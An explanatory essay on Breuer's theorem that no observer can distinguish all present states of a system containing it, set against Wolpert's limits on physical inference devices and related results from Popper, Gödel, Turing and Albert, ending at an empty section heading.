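# Breuer's theorem on the impossibility of accurate self-measurement, and what it implies for AI self-knowledge

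## What problem was Breuer trying to solve?

Thomas Breuer proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (*Philosophy of Science*, 1995) that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains that observer. The theorem holds in both classical physics and quantum mechanics, whether the system evolves deterministically or partly by chance.

An observer in this sense can be a person, a camera or a computer program, as long as its internal state after a measurement depends on what it measured. Because the definition is so broad, a theorem from the foundations of physics might bear on what an AI system can find out about itself. Breuer, however, wanted to know whether a physical theory can be true of everything, including the people and instruments that test it.

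### A world of two bits

The vocabulary is easiest to learn from the smallest possible example, a world of two bits, each either 0 or 1. One bit is the observer and the other is everything else.

A *state* is a complete specification of how a system is at one moment. The *whole system* is the pair of bits, so it has four states: 00, 01, 10 and 11, with the observer's bit written first. The *observer* is the part of the whole system whose own state carries the measurement result, and here it has only two states, 0 and 1. The *restriction* is the map that takes a state of the whole system to the state of the observer within it. In this world it simply drops the second digit:

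R(00) = R(01) = 0, and R(10) = R(11) = 1.

*Self-measurement* is the observer's attempt to determine the state of the whole system, its own state included.

To distinguish two states, the observer itself has to end up different depending on which one holds. If two states differ only in the outside bit, the observer is the same in both, so it cannot distinguish 00 from 01, or 10 from 11.

The observer can still learn about the outside. Suppose some interaction copies the outside bit into the observer's bit. The pair is then in state 00 or 11, so a 0 in the observer reliably indicates a 0 outside. This inference is reliable only because the copying rules out 01 and 10. Breuer asked whether any observer, however large or well built, could distinguish *all* the states of a system that contains it.

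Counting states explains why an observer made of bits cannot measure a whole system that contains it, but the argument fails for quantities that vary continuously. S. N. Mayburov relies on counting in *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008), which calls the reason obvious in the classical case: the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (independent ways of varying) than the whole. But suppose the observer's state is one number between 0 and 1, and the state of the outside world is another. Interleaving their digits turns 0.135… and 0.246… into 0.123456…, so a single number can encode both, and the observer does not run out of states. If it still cannot measure the whole system, the reason must be that part of what it has to record is its own state, which the act of recording fixes. Breuer's proof therefore uses a consistency requirement, the meshing condition, as well as the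 fact that the observer is smaller than the whole.

### Theories that cover their own instruments

Physicists can usually ignore this because, in ordinary measurements, they use a second theory to describe the measuring instrument. An astronomer describes a planet with mechanics and the telescope with optics, and assumes that the light reaching the telescope has not moved the planet. The telescope is not part of the planet, and nobody expects mechanics to explain how the astronomer gains knowledge of the planet.

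A theory of everything can't rely on a second theory to explain measurement. Hansen and Wolf (2018) point out in *The Measurement Problem Is the "Measurement" Problem* that a fundamental theory must itself model how information comes out of a system. If the theory is valid for all physical things, including observers, it must describe observers in the act of testing it. The physicist Peter Mittelstaedt (2009) put this in a heading in *Universality and self-referentiality in quantum mechanics*: "Universality implies self-referentiality". He thought the case for the universality of quantum mechanics was good, because no experiment had contradicted the theory in some seventy years and its formal structure rests on so few assumptions that there is little room for an alternative.

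Self-reference causes trouble in quantum mechanics. The theory describes a system by a wave function, which changes smoothly between measurements according to Schrödinger's equation. The equation allows superpositions, in which a particle has no single position but a combination of several. If such a particle interacts with a pointer, and the equation applies to the pointer too, the pointer should end up in a superposition of several readings. But physicists only ever see one reading. Textbooks therefore add another rule, the "collapse" or "reduction" of the wave function, which applies when someone makes a measurement. The quantum measurement problem is to explain how this rule fits with Schrödinger's equation, given that instruments are made of the same stuff as everything else.

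John von Neumann, whose 1932 book brought the measurement problem into the physics literature, applied quantum mechanics to the apparatus as well as to the object. He showed that the predicted statistics for the object are the same whether one draws the line between object and apparatus or between apparatus and observer. Niels Bohr insisted that the last instruments in the chain be described classically and kept outside the quantum treatment. Breuer took the two men as opposites. On his reading, von Neumann assumed that quantum mechanics is universally valid and so ran into the measurement problem, while Bohr denied this on purely logical grounds and so avoided the problem. This contrast may be too neat as history, since *Were Bohr and von Neumann really in conflict over quantum measurements?* (EPJ H, 2024) reports an analysis on which their views were closer than physicists had supposed.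 But it led Breuer to ask whether logic alone prevents a theory from fully covering its own observers. Many people had suggested some such obstacle, and if it exists, it supports a refusal like Bohr's.

Breuer (1996) worked out the quantum form of this obstacle in a follow-up paper, *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements*. He concluded that an apparatus cannot determine whether the state of the joint system of itself and the measured object contains interference terms. Those terms distinguish a real superposition from ignorance about which outcome occurred. An apparatus could therefore systematically mistake a superposition for a state without interference, and only an observer outside the joint system could notice.

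This resembles a thought experiment of Eugene Wigner's, in which Wigner uses quantum mechanics to describe a friend who is making a measurement. Hansen and Wolf remark that self-measurement is "as if Wigner had been his own friend". They object that deriving a contradiction from either story requires equating an experience ("I saw the value 3") with a symbol in the theory's formal language, and they doubt that any formal language can capture experience exhaustively. This objection is serious when the observer is a person, but it has much less force when the observer is an instrument or a program, because the result of a measurement is then just a state of some register. Breuer's framework requires no more than that. Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, likewise treats an outcome as a property of the observer's state at the end of the interaction.

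### Popper, Dalla Chiara and Roessler

Of the suggestions Breuer's paper cites, three matter most here, and Karl Popper's is the earliest. In a two-part article of 1950, Popper argued that even classical physics leaves room for indeterminism, because a predicting machine that is itself a physical object cannot predict everything about its own future. Hansen and Wolf summarise the core of his argument as follows: one can get information out of a classical system only by interacting with it, and the interaction causes disturbances that one cannot trace within classical mechanics.

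In classical physics, however, disturbance is a weak reason for pessimism about self-measurement. Karl Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, gives the example of two coupled oscillators, a very heavy one as the object and a very light one as the measuring device. Making the device lighter can reduce its effect on the object as far as one likes. Only quantum mechanics prevents this, because an interaction must exchange at least one quantum of action. The two-bit world suggests a stronger reason for pessimism, since even if measurement disturbs nothing, the observer has only one bit, which is the same in 00 and 01. Breuer improved on Popper partly because his theorem covers classical systems without assuming anything about disturbance.

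Maria Luisa Dalla Chiara (1977), in *Logical Self Reference, Set Theoretical Paradoxes and the Measurement Problem*, approached the subject from logic, with a theorem of Alfred Tarski's in mind. If a consistent language is rich enough to express arithmetic, it cannot also contain a predicate that correctly sorts its own sentences into true and false, because that would allow a version of "this sentence is false". Truth for the language has to be defined in a richer *metalanguage*. Dalla Chiara saw the measurement problem as a similar question about "semantical closure", the question of how far a consistent theory can include the objects and concepts of its metatheory, the theory in which one talks about it. In her answer, an apparatus that reduces the wave function is only a "metatheoretical object", a phrase of hers that Livadas (2007) quotes in *The expressional limits of formal languages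 in the notion of observation*. Physicists can refer to such an apparatus when they discuss quantum mechanics, but they cannot describe it within the theory as another physical system.

Breuer adopted the comparison with Tarski. He argued that once a theory can describe the apparatus, the object and the interaction between them, one can bring the concept of observation into the theory's own language (cited in Mathen, 2004, *On the Inherent Incompleteness of Scientific Theories*). Observation then plays the role that truth plays for Tarski, and self-reference becomes possible. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic and a mechanical list of axioms contains statements it can neither prove nor refute. Gödel first mentioned it in public in 1930, during a discussion of a talk by von Neumann. In *John von Neumann met Kurt Gödel*, Breuer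 (1999) asked whether self-reference is central to both the incompleteness theorem and the measurement problem. The comparison calls for caution, because a world of two bits contains no sentences or arithmetic, so neither Gödel's theorem nor Tarski's applies to it, yet its observer still cannot distinguish 00 from 01.

In a 1987 essay, Otto Roessler used the word "endophysics" for physics as an inhabitant of the world must do it. He contrasted this with physics done from outside, for instance by a programmer who inspects every variable of a simulated universe, and argued that the two may produce different pictures of the same world. In the two-bit example, the programmer distinguishes four states and the inhabitant only two. Svozil, who draws on Roessler, holds that all empirical evidence comes from the inside position, since real observers can learn about an object only by interacting with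 it.

### Present, future and proof

Popper, Breuer and Gödel described limits on separate tasks. Popper's machine fails to predict its own future, Breuer's observer fails to determine the present state, and Gödel's theorem is about what a formal system can prove. A system may fail at one of these tasks and succeed at another, so a phrase like "nothing can fully know itself" is too general to distinguish them.

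The two bits are enough to show it. Add a rule for how the world changes: at every tick the outside bit flips and the observer's bit stays as it is. An observer in state 0 does not distinguish 00 from 01. Its own next state is 0 either way. So *self-prediction*, a system's forecast of its own future state or behaviour, can succeed on a particular point although self-measurement has failed. Now change the rule, so that at every tick a fair coin decides the observer's bit. Even someone outside who sees both bits perfectly cannot say what the observer's next state will be. Here complete knowledge of the present is no help with the future. Breuer's theorem is indifferent between these two rules, because it concerns the states a system could be in at one moment and leaves aside how it moves from one to the next. (He dealt with the past in a separate article of 1998, "Ignorance of the own past".)

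A system performs *self-verification* when it establishes that it has some stated property, such as being safe or correct. Under the original rule, for example, the observer's bit never changes, and anyone who has the rule can prove this by checking four cases, without measuring anything. A single bit has no room for such a proof, but a larger observer with the rule in its memory might, and it would not first have to find out which state it was in. Properties like safety and correctness usually concern everything the system could do under its rules, so even a perfect measurement of its present state would not establish them.

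Self-description is easy to confuse with all three. A program can contain a complete description of itself, even though this seems to require a description of the description, and so on without end. Svozil uses the recursion theorem, a standard result about computable functions, to derive a program that prints its own full description whatever input it receives. That program has complete information about its code, but its present state also includes whatever is in memory at that moment. Having the code also doesn't guarantee being able to predict what the program will do. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem showed that no general procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop, even though each step of its run determines the next.

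## How does the proof work, and what does it leave possible?

Breuer's proof takes only a few lines once its assumptions are in place. Its main tool is the *inference map*, a map from readings to conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2002) describes how it works. Given a set of observer states, the map returns every state of the whole system that is compatible with the observer being in one of them after the measurement. The result for a set of observer states is the union of the results for each state, so we only need to define the map for single states. Let I(a) be the set of whole-system states that an observer in state a may infer.

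The theorem rests on three assumptions:

1. *Proper inclusion*: at least two different states of the whole, s and t, have the same observer state, so R(s) = R(t).
2. The *meshing condition*: in every whole-system state that belongs to I(a), the observer is in state a.
3. The inference never excludes the true state: if the whole is in state s, then s belongs to I(R(s)). The word "compatible" already implies this.

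An observer distinguishes two states if one reading allows the first and excludes the second, and another reading does the reverse.

Proper inclusion guarantees that there are two different states, s and t, with the same observer state a. If the whole is in s, the observer reads a, so I(a) must contain s. For the same reason it must contain t. For any other reading b, I(b) contains neither s nor t, because the meshing condition allows it to contain only states in which the observer is in b. No reading therefore lets the observer distinguish s from t.

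Without the third assumption, an observer could guess. In the two-bit world, the rule I(0) = {00}, I(1) = {10} assigns a single state to each reading and satisfies the meshing condition, but it is wrong whenever the outside bit is 1. The meshing condition excludes rules in which a reading of 1 stands for the state 00, because an observer in state 1 would then conclude that it is in state 0. Together, the third assumption and the meshing condition require I(a) to be the set of all whole-system states in which the observer is in state a.

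The phrase "all present states" in Breuer's abstract means all the states that the system could be in now. A thermometer distinguishes possible temperatures in the same sense, although the room has only one at a time. Garret (2015), in *Why QM is the only possible theory of nature*, misreads the phrase when objecting that it makes no sense because a system can only be in one state at a time.

The theorem also does not make every state ambiguous. Suppose 11 cannot occur in the two-bit world, which leaves 00, 01 and 10. An observer that reads 1 then knows the exact state of the whole, including its own. Proper inclusion still holds because of 00 and 01, the only two states this observer confuses.

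### Counting, and why infinity does not help

For a machine with finite memory it is easy to work out how much the observer misses. An observer of k bits has 2^k states and a whole system of m bits has 2^m, so the observer sorts the states of the whole into at most 2^k classes and is blind to differences within a class. Take a machine with ten bits of memory, four of which form a status register, and let the register be the observer. The register has 16 states and the machine has 1,024, so a class holds 64 states on average. (Here every class holds exactly 64, one for each setting of the other six bits.)

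Adding memory to the register does not help. With a fifth register bit, the machine has eleven bits and therefore 2,048 states, divided into 32 classes that still hold 64 states each. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (2024) uses a general model of physical interactions to reach a similar conclusion, that a "meta-level" component, which monitors the rest of the system, cannot gain a complete representation of the system through new powers of observation or control.

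We could instead extend the register to include all six bits outside it. The observer would then be the whole machine, so proper inclusion would fail. Each state would have its own reading, but only in the sense that the machine is in whatever state it is in. Aerts, however, identifies a state with the collection of properties that hold in it, and concludes that no observer can perfectly observe even its own state.

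A counting argument does not settle the continuous case, because the observer can combine its own number, 0.135…, with the outside number, 0.246…, by interleaving their digits. But recording the result changes the observer's number to 0.123456…, so the record is accurate only about the state *before* the recording. It violates the meshing condition if read as a description of the present state.

In some states the observer can even be right about the present. Suppose the outside is still at 0.246… and the observer is at 0.1224264…. The observer's digits in even positions (2, 4, 6, …) give the outside number, those in odd positions (1, 2, 2, 4, …) give its own number, and the pattern can continue forever. This observer contains a complete and correct description of the whole, including itself. But the outside could just as well be at 0.777… with the observer unchanged, and then the description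 would be false. The proof covers this case because it needs only two states of the whole system that share an observer state, however many states there are. The example also illustrates a second conclusion of *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, that a system cannot in general test its own self-model empirically.

### Is the theorem trivial?

The proof is so short that the theorem may seem trivial. It would seem to follow simply from the fact that a part is smaller than the whole and so can't mirror it. Mayburov's *Relational Quantum Measurements, Information, and State Collapse*, a conference talk from 2000, already gave the degrees-of-freedom explanation that he repeated in *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse*. One can also object that proper inclusion nearly assumes the conclusion. It posits two states in which the observer's own state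 is the same, and it is a short step from there to saying that the observer can't tell them apart.

For finite machines, the argument using I(a) is little more than counting states. A four-bit instrument cannot distinguish the 1,024 states of the ten-bit machine, whether it is inside the machine or outside. The only difference is that an engineer can always build a large enough instrument outside the machine, but never inside it.

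The continuous case is the best reply to the objection that the observer fails only because it is too small. A second instrument outside the world of two numbers, with the same capacity as the observer inside (one number between 0 and 1), can distinguish every state of that world by interleaving the digits of the two numbers. Its record stays true because making the record need not change either number. The inside observer has the same capacity but cannot do this, so the difference must come from position, not size. Proper inclusion is also not a logical truth, because it holds when the observer and the outside can vary independently but fails if the laws of the world tie them together tightly enough.

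### The quantum case

In quantum mechanics the observer's own state is its *reduced state*, which fixes the statistics of every possible measurement on the observer alone. Physicists calculate it from the joint state with the partial trace, which averages over everything outside the observer. Here the partial trace is the restriction R.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a convenient example: a light-emitting diode that goes on if an electron's spin is up and off if the spin is down. Let the diode be the observer. If the electron starts in an equal superposition of up and down, the pair ends in the joint state

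(|up, on⟩ + |down, off⟩)/√2.

Changing the plus sign to a minus gives a different joint state. A third possibility is a mixture, where the pair is in either |up, on⟩ or |down, off⟩, with probability one half each and no superposition. The diode's reduced state is the same in all three cases, and so is the electron's. In the two-bit world, an observer that somehow learned the outside bit would know everything, but here complete information about the diode and the electron separately would not determine their joint state.

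An outside observer can detect the difference. Mayburov defines a quantity for the pair that is sensitive to interference between the two branches. Its average value is +1, −1 and 0, respectively, for the three joint states above. Mayburov argues that the diode cannot measure this quantity itself, because the quantity is incompatible with the spin measurement the diode is making.

Breuer's corollary is that no observer can measure the EPR correlations between itself and an outside system. These are the correlations between separate quantum systems that Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen discussed in 1935. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy words the corollary more carefully, as the claim that no apparatus can measure all of these correlations. It also reports a theorem of David Mermin's that connects the corollary to the main result. The correlations among the parts of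 a quantum system determine its joint state uniquely, so an observer that had measured them all would know the joint state of a system containing itself.

Becoming entangled with something creates a correlation but does not measure that correlation. To measure it, the observer would have to end up different depending on which correlation holds, and the diode ends up the same for the plus sign and the minus sign. This answers Garret's objection that the corollary must be wrong because measuring something means becoming entangled with it.

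Breuer's term "subjective decoherence" refers to this same limit on the inside observer. Ordinary decoherence is the loss of observable interference when a system interacts with its surroundings. In subjective decoherence, the interference is unobservable only to the inside observer.

Mayburov raises two difficulties. One is that Breuer assumes without argument that the partial trace gives the state available to the observer. Mayburov suggests that this assumption could fail, because the observer is entangled with the object and might be sensitive to more than its own internal excitations. This is hard to believe for an instrument or a program, because its register would have to contain information that nobody could extract by examining it.

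The other, more serious difficulty concerns single runs. The diode's reduced state is the same for the superposition and the mixture only if "the mixture" describes many runs together. In any one run of the mixture, the diode is either on or off, and neither is the fifty-fifty reduced state, so the theorem's condition fails. By Mayburov's account, Breuer noticed this and concluded that the argument does not explain why an observer sees a collapse in an individual event. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* goes further and claims that the observer can tell the superposition from the mixture "from inside". That doesn't follow, because anyone who inspects a diode in the fifty-fifty state will find it on half the time, so finding it on does not show whether the state was a superposition or a mixture. Subjective decoherence is well supported as a claim about statistics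 over many runs, but the theorem leaves the question open for a single run.

### Albert's automaton

In 1983 the philosopher David Albert described a quantum automaton that seems to do what Breuer's corollary forbids. In *The Gödelizing Quantum-Mechanical Automata*, Yurov sets out the steps and adds his own interpretation in terms of Gödel's theorem.

The automaton measures a quantity P of a system that is in a superposition of different values of P, and stores the result in a first memory. The system and that memory are then in a joint superposition like the diode's. This joint state has a definite value of another quantity, U, which belongs to the system and the first memory together and is incompatible with P. The automaton then measures U and stores the result in a second memory. Because U already has a definite value, this measurement doesn't disturb the joint state, so the first memory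 still agrees with P and the second contains the right value of U. A separate automaton could not get both right, because for it P and U are incompatible quantities of an external object. Albert concluded that an automaton can predict some combinations of facts only about itself.

Monton (1998), in *Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement*, accepts that one can predict and measure the values of two incompatible quantities in this way, but denies that one can *know* both values at once. The textbook rule for assigning values gives some reason to agree with him. Under that rule, a quantity has a value only when the system's state makes that value definite, and Albert's final state does not do this for P. The first memory is certain to match P, but there is no particular value that they share.

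Breuer's theorem holds whichever of them is right about knowledge. The second memory measures a system to which it does not belong, so in Breuer's terms it is an outside observer, even though it is inside the same automaton. If both memories together count as the observer, the theorem applies again. Suppose the first memory and the system had been in a mixture, and the second memory happened to contain the same value of U. The automaton's reduced state would be the same as in Albert's case, but its second record would be false. Albert's automaton gets U right because of how the experiment started, and nothing in its memories can confirm that the experiment started that way.

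### What an observer can still find out

The theorem does not apply to an observer outside the system, but such an observer can't measure the interference between the diode's two branches and also learn, in the same run, which way the spin was. If it tries to measure a larger system that includes itself, it becomes an inside observer too. Brown (2009), in *Relational Quantum Mechanics and the Determinacy Problem*, discusses the physicist Carlo Rovelli's interpretation, in which quantum states exist only relative to an observer. Complete self-measurement is also impossible in this interpretation because, according to Rovelli, information is correlation, and "there is no meaning in being correlated with oneself". Brown does not regard the outsider's description as more complete, because the inside observer can know the result at a time when the outsider does not.

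An observer inside a system can read a property of the whole system exactly when that property depends only on the observer's own state. If two states of the system share an observer state but differ in the property, the observer gets the same reading in both and can't tell which value the property has. In the ten-bit machine, the register can show whether its own first bit is 1, but not whether the number of 1s in the entire memory is even.

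Correlations let the observer read more, as copying the outside bit did in the two-bit world. If the ten-bit machine's circuits allow only 16 of the 1,024 states, one for each setting of the register, proper inclusion fails and the register reveals the state of the entire machine. This holds only while the circuits work, and a fault in them may not show up in the register.

The proof doesn't directly cover records of the past, because the meshing condition ties a reading to the observer's *present* state, and the observer may have been in a different state a moment ago. In his 1998 article, Breuer extended the result to past states by assuming that the world is deterministic. For example, suppose the laws pair every past state of the whole system with exactly one present state, and vice versa. An observer that could distinguish all past states could then calculate forward and distinguish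 all present ones, which the theorem rules out.

This argument fails if the world involves chance. Suppose the observer in the two-bit world starts in a known state, 0, and copies the outside bit, and then a coin toss resets the outside bit. The observer now has a perfect record of the whole world's earlier state but doesn't know the outside bit's present value. The theorem about present states holds with or without chance.

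A program that prints its own source code can look like a counterexample to this. It uses the same text twice, once as an instruction and once as the material the instruction acts on. An English version is: Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows the instruction reproduces it in full.

Svozil derives the general case as follows. Suppose all programs are numbered, and let φₙ be the function that program n computes. A mechanical recipe r turns any number y into a program that ignores its input x and prints y, so φ_r(y)(x) = y. The recursion theorem guarantees that, for any such recipe, some program n₀ computes the same function as r(n₀). Program n₀ therefore prints n₀, its own description, whatever its input.

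This is compatible with Breuer's theorem, because the printout leaves out the program's running state. The printout also can't be used to tell which program produced it, since a longer program that stores the text of n₀ and prints it has the same output. Svozil adds that possessing a complete description is different from discovering one, because no general procedure can work out a system's rules from its behaviour.

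## How do Wolpert's limits on inference differ from Breuer's?

Breuer's observer fails because its own state is the same in two different states of the whole system. David Wolpert (2007) proved in *Physical limits of inference* that any device that observes, predicts or remembers can also fail when it has to get only one bit right and has plenty of room to store it. His theorems, like Breuer's, concern a device that is part of the world it describes, but the failures have a different cause and occur in different cases.

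### What counts as an inference device

Wolpert starts with the set U of all possible histories of the universe. A history u covers all of time and includes everything the device does. An *inference device* is a pair of functions on these histories:

- The *setup function* X gives the way the device is set up in history u, including the question it has to answer.
- The *conclusion function* Y gives its answer, +1 for yes and −1 for no. Both answers must occur somewhere in U.

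For a weather forecaster, X(u) could be the question she considers at nine o'clock together with the settings of her instruments, and Y(u) could be her answer at eleven. The definition doesn't fix the order of events, so it covers both predicting the weather after eleven and remembering the weather before nine.

Let Γ be the quantity she wants to know, such as the state of the sky at noon. The device *weakly infers* Γ if every possible value γ has some setup x that guarantees a right answer to the question "Is it γ?". In every history where X(u) = x, we need

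Y(u) = +1 if Γ(u) = γ, and Y(u) = −1 if not.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives an example with only three histories. In terms of the weather, it looks like this:

| History | Setup X | Conclusion Y | Sky at noon Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | clear |
| b | 2 | no | clear |
| c | 1 | no | cloudy |

Setup 1 answers "Is it clear?" correctly in both of its histories, a and c. Setup 2 answers "Is it cloudy?" correctly, but only because it never occurs under a cloudy sky. The device therefore counts as inferring the state of the sky under Wolpert's definition, even though setup 2 would be a poor way to check for clouds. Such a loose definition makes an impossibility proof stronger, because a device that can't meet it can't meet a stricter one either.

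### No device can infer its own conclusion

To prove this, let Γ be Y itself. There are now two questions to answer. The right answer to "Is your answer yes?" is Y, so any setup will do. The right answer to "Is your answer no?" is −Y, so we need a setup x for which

Y(u) = −Y(u)

in every history where X(u) = x. There is at least one such history, since x is a setup that occurs. But Y(u) is either +1 or −1, and neither number equals its own negative. So no setup works.

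Wolpert turns this into a question about the physical world. Suppose the laws of physics are deterministic and never merge two different states into one, and a machine displays yes or no at eleven. Let H be the set of states the universe could be in at noon if the display shows yes at eleven. The machine is asked, "Will the universe be outside H at noon?" If it answers yes, the universe will be inside H, and if it answers no, the universe will be outside H, so either answer is wrong.

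More computing power doesn't remove the limit, and neither does putting the correct answer into the machine's program. We could build a second machine for the questions the first can't answer, but the two together form a new device, which can't infer its own conclusion.

Wolpert's theorem allows a computer to report at one o'clock what it concluded at noon, because he counts a computer at two different times as two devices, and one device can infer another's conclusion.

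### Two devices cannot infer each other

Wolpert calls two devices *distinguishable* if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. His other central theorem is that at most one of two distinguishable devices can infer the other's conclusion.

The proof supposes that they can. Write X₁ and Y₁ for one device and X₂ and Y₂ for the other.

1. Since the first device infers Y₂, it has a setup x₁ that correctly answers "Is Y₂ yes?". Whenever X₁ = x₁, we have Y₁ = Y₂.
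2. Since the second device infers Y₁, it has a setup x₂ that correctly answers "Is Y₁ no?". Whenever X₂ = x₂, we have Y₂ = −Y₁.
3. Since the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups. In that history Y₁ = Y₂ = −Y₁, which is impossible.

Suppose two banks each have a forecasting machine that announces "rise" or "fall". The first bank sets its machine to announce the same as the second machine, and the second bank sets its machine to announce the opposite of the first. If the announcements match, the second machine has failed. If they differ, the first has failed. So exactly one machine fails every time, however good the two are.

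The theorem holds only if the setups are independent. Suppose a single switch controls both machines, so that they always agree in position 1 and always disagree in position 2. Each machine then infers the other, because the combination "one matches, one differs" never occurs. Three devices can also form a circle in which each infers the next, even if every pair is distinguishable. Wolpert proves that this circle is impossible if all three setups can vary freely together.

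Wolpert also defines *strong inference*, which corresponds to one computer emulating another. To strongly infer another device, a device must be able to force any setup on it and correctly answer questions about the resulting conclusion. No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if their setups are linked.

### The diagonal argument and the halting problem

Reversing an answer to create a contradiction is called a diagonal argument, and Turing used one for the halting problem. Suppose a program H could decide whether any program eventually stops on any input. We could then write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. If we give D its own text, it stops exactly when H's answer is that it doesn't, so H can't exist. The name "diagonal" comes from a table with a row for every program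 and a column for every program's text. The entries for programs that read their own text lie on the diagonal, and D reverses them.

Wolpert's proof reverses the device's answer by asking it, "Is your answer no?" Wolpert calls the result an analogue of the halting theorem and shows how to turn any Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) into an inference device. The device's setup is the machine's input together with a question about its run, and its conclusion is the answer.

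But the two results cover different machines. Turing's proof concerns programs with unlimited memory. A deterministic machine with finite memory must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever, so a large enough computer can determine which by simulating it. Wolpert's proof requires only two possible answers, so it holds in a finite universe and for machines more powerful than any Turing machine.

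An earlier version of Wolpert's theory avoided self-reference. In *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, Wolpert assumes that the universe contains at least two computers and derives a version of the liar paradox from the pair. He concludes that no computer can be sure of predicting the future of every system outside it before that future happens. The companion paper, *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II*, develops further parallels with Turing machines, including versions of the halting theorem.

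### When the answers only have to be probably right

Both proofs concern answers guaranteed to be right. To deal with fallible devices, Wolpert assigns each history a probability and defines a device's accuracy. For each question, he takes the device's best setup and subtracts the probability of a wrong answer from the probability of a right one. He then averages these differences over all the questions, so a perfect device scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.

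Now take two devices with two setups each, and choose the setups by independent tosses of a fair coin. If their accuracies at inferring each other are ε₁ and ε₂, then

ε₁ε₂ ≤ 1/4.

Both can reach 1/2, in which case each device answers one of the two questions about the other perfectly and does no better than guessing on the remaining one.

The algebra in Wolpert's proof also gives a tighter bound. Label each device's setups −1 and +1. Let a be the difference between the probabilities that the conclusions agree in the two cases where the labels are the same, and b the corresponding difference where the labels are opposite. The accuracies are then |a + b|/2 and |a − b|/2. Their sum is whichever of |a| and |b| is larger, so

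ε₁ + ε₂ ≤ 1.

If one device infers a second perfectly, the second can do no better than guess about the first. The product bound alone would allow the second an accuracy of up to 1/4.

These bounds depend on the coin tosses being independent. In the 2017 paper, Wolpert proves that two distinguishable devices can both come as close to perfect accuracy as we like if their setups are correlated. For example, suppose that in 94% of histories both banks set their machines to match, and the machines agree. Each of the other three combinations of settings occurs in 2% of histories, and the machines then disagree. A machine set to differ is always right, and a machine set to match is right in 94 of every 96 cases, so both machines have an accuracy of about 0.98 even though every combination of settings occurs. Mutual prediction can therefore be almost perfect, as long as the combination that prevents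 it is rare.

### From inference to knowledge

Weak inference is a poor account of knowledge, because a device can infer the colour of the sky without ever naming it. It only has to set itself up so that "no" is the right answer to each question. Wolpert therefore defines *physical knowledge*. A device knows that Γ = γ over a set W of histories if it meets three conditions:

1. It weakly infers Γ, using a fixed setup for each question, and these setups give right answers outside W as well.
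2. The setup for "Is it γ?" occurs in W, and the answer there is always yes.
3. The setup for every other value also occurs in W, and the answer there is always no.

This avoids a well-known problem in the logic of knowledge. In standard theories, an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, so anyone who knows the product of two huge primes must also know the primes. Physical knowledge doesn't have to include such consequences. For example, a thermometer may reliably show whether the temperature is exactly 10°C but give the same "no" at 5°C and −5°C. In this physical sense, it can know that the temperature is 10°C without knowing that it is above freezing.

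The impossibility theorems carry over to knowledge. Every device has some quantity whose value it never knows, whichever set W we choose. Of any two distinguishable devices, at least one never knows the other's conclusion.

Wolpert argues that physical knowledge also excludes absurd cases. Some older definitions imply that a rock on the moon knows whether it is in sunlight, because its temperature depends on it. He denies that the rock has physical knowledge, since it can't answer questions. But X and Y can be any functions of the history, so it is easy to make a device out of a rock. Suppose the rock is warm exactly when it is in sunlight, and a pebble can lie to its left or its right. The pebble's position is the setup. When the pebble is on the left, "warm" counts as yes and "cold" as no. When it is on the right, the answers are reversed. The device then correctly answers "Is it sunny?"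 with the pebble on the left and "Is it dark?" with the pebble on the right. If W is the set of sunny histories, all three conditions hold, so by Wolpert's definition the rock and the pebble together know that the sun is shining.

Whoever chooses X and Y can build into them the inference that the device is supposed to do. For example, we could credit a file of raw barometer readings with a weather forecast by building the forecasting model into Y.

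Wolpert acknowledges that weak inference demands very little. A device can satisfy the definition with answers that are right by accident, and it need not know which question it is answering. He replies that the impossibility results still hold if stricter conditions are added. This is a good defence of the theorems, but the definitions are still too weak to show that a particular machine *does* know something.

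### Does either theorem imply the other?

The main differences are these:

| | Breuer | Wolpert |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Distinguish all present states of the whole system | Answer yes-or-no questions about any time |
| Why it fails | Two states of the whole system share an observer state | The right answer is the reverse of the device's own answer |
| What removes the limit | Laws that leave only one whole-system state for each observer state | Linked setups, in the case of two devices; nothing, in the case of a device's own conclusion |
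| What an outsider can do | Distinguish the states | Infer the device's conclusion |
| The effect of chance | The theorem still holds | Two devices can infer each other almost perfectly |

The two limits differ most on the observer's own state. Breuer's observer can always read its own bit, because a change in the bit's value is a change in the observer's state. But Wolpert's device can't infer its own conclusion, because it must also be able to answer "Is your answer no?" using the same bit.

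Breuer's theorem therefore doesn't imply Wolpert's. If the observer is the whole ten-bit machine, proper inclusion fails and Breuer's theorem sets no limit. But if one of the ten bits is the machine's conclusion, the machine still can't infer that bit, by Wolpert's theorem. Wolpert even allows the device to be the entire universe.

Wolpert's theorems don't imply Breuer's either, as the two-bit world shows. Suppose the observer's bit is its conclusion, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. One setup always leaves the world in state 00, another always leaves it in 01, and others lead to 10 and 11. To answer "Is the state 00?", the observer uses the setup that leads to 01. Its bit is then 0, so it correctly answers no. For each of the other three states, it uses the setup that leads to 00 and again correctly answers no. The observer therefore weakly infers the complete state of the world, including its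 own bit. But its bit is 0 in both 00 and 01, so it can't distinguish them in Breuer's sense.

One of Wolpert's lesser-known results comes close to the counting version of Breuer's theorem. Wolpert defines a *self-aware* device as one that has a question as well as an answer, and that can combine any of its questions with either answer, so n questions give 2n combinations. The device would need at least 2n questions to ask about each combination ("Are you considering this question and answering yes?"), but it has only n. So a device with finitely many questions can't even ask everything about itself. This argument fails when there are infinitely many questions, whereas Breuer's theorem holds for any number of states.

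### Was Breuer a precursor of Wolpert?

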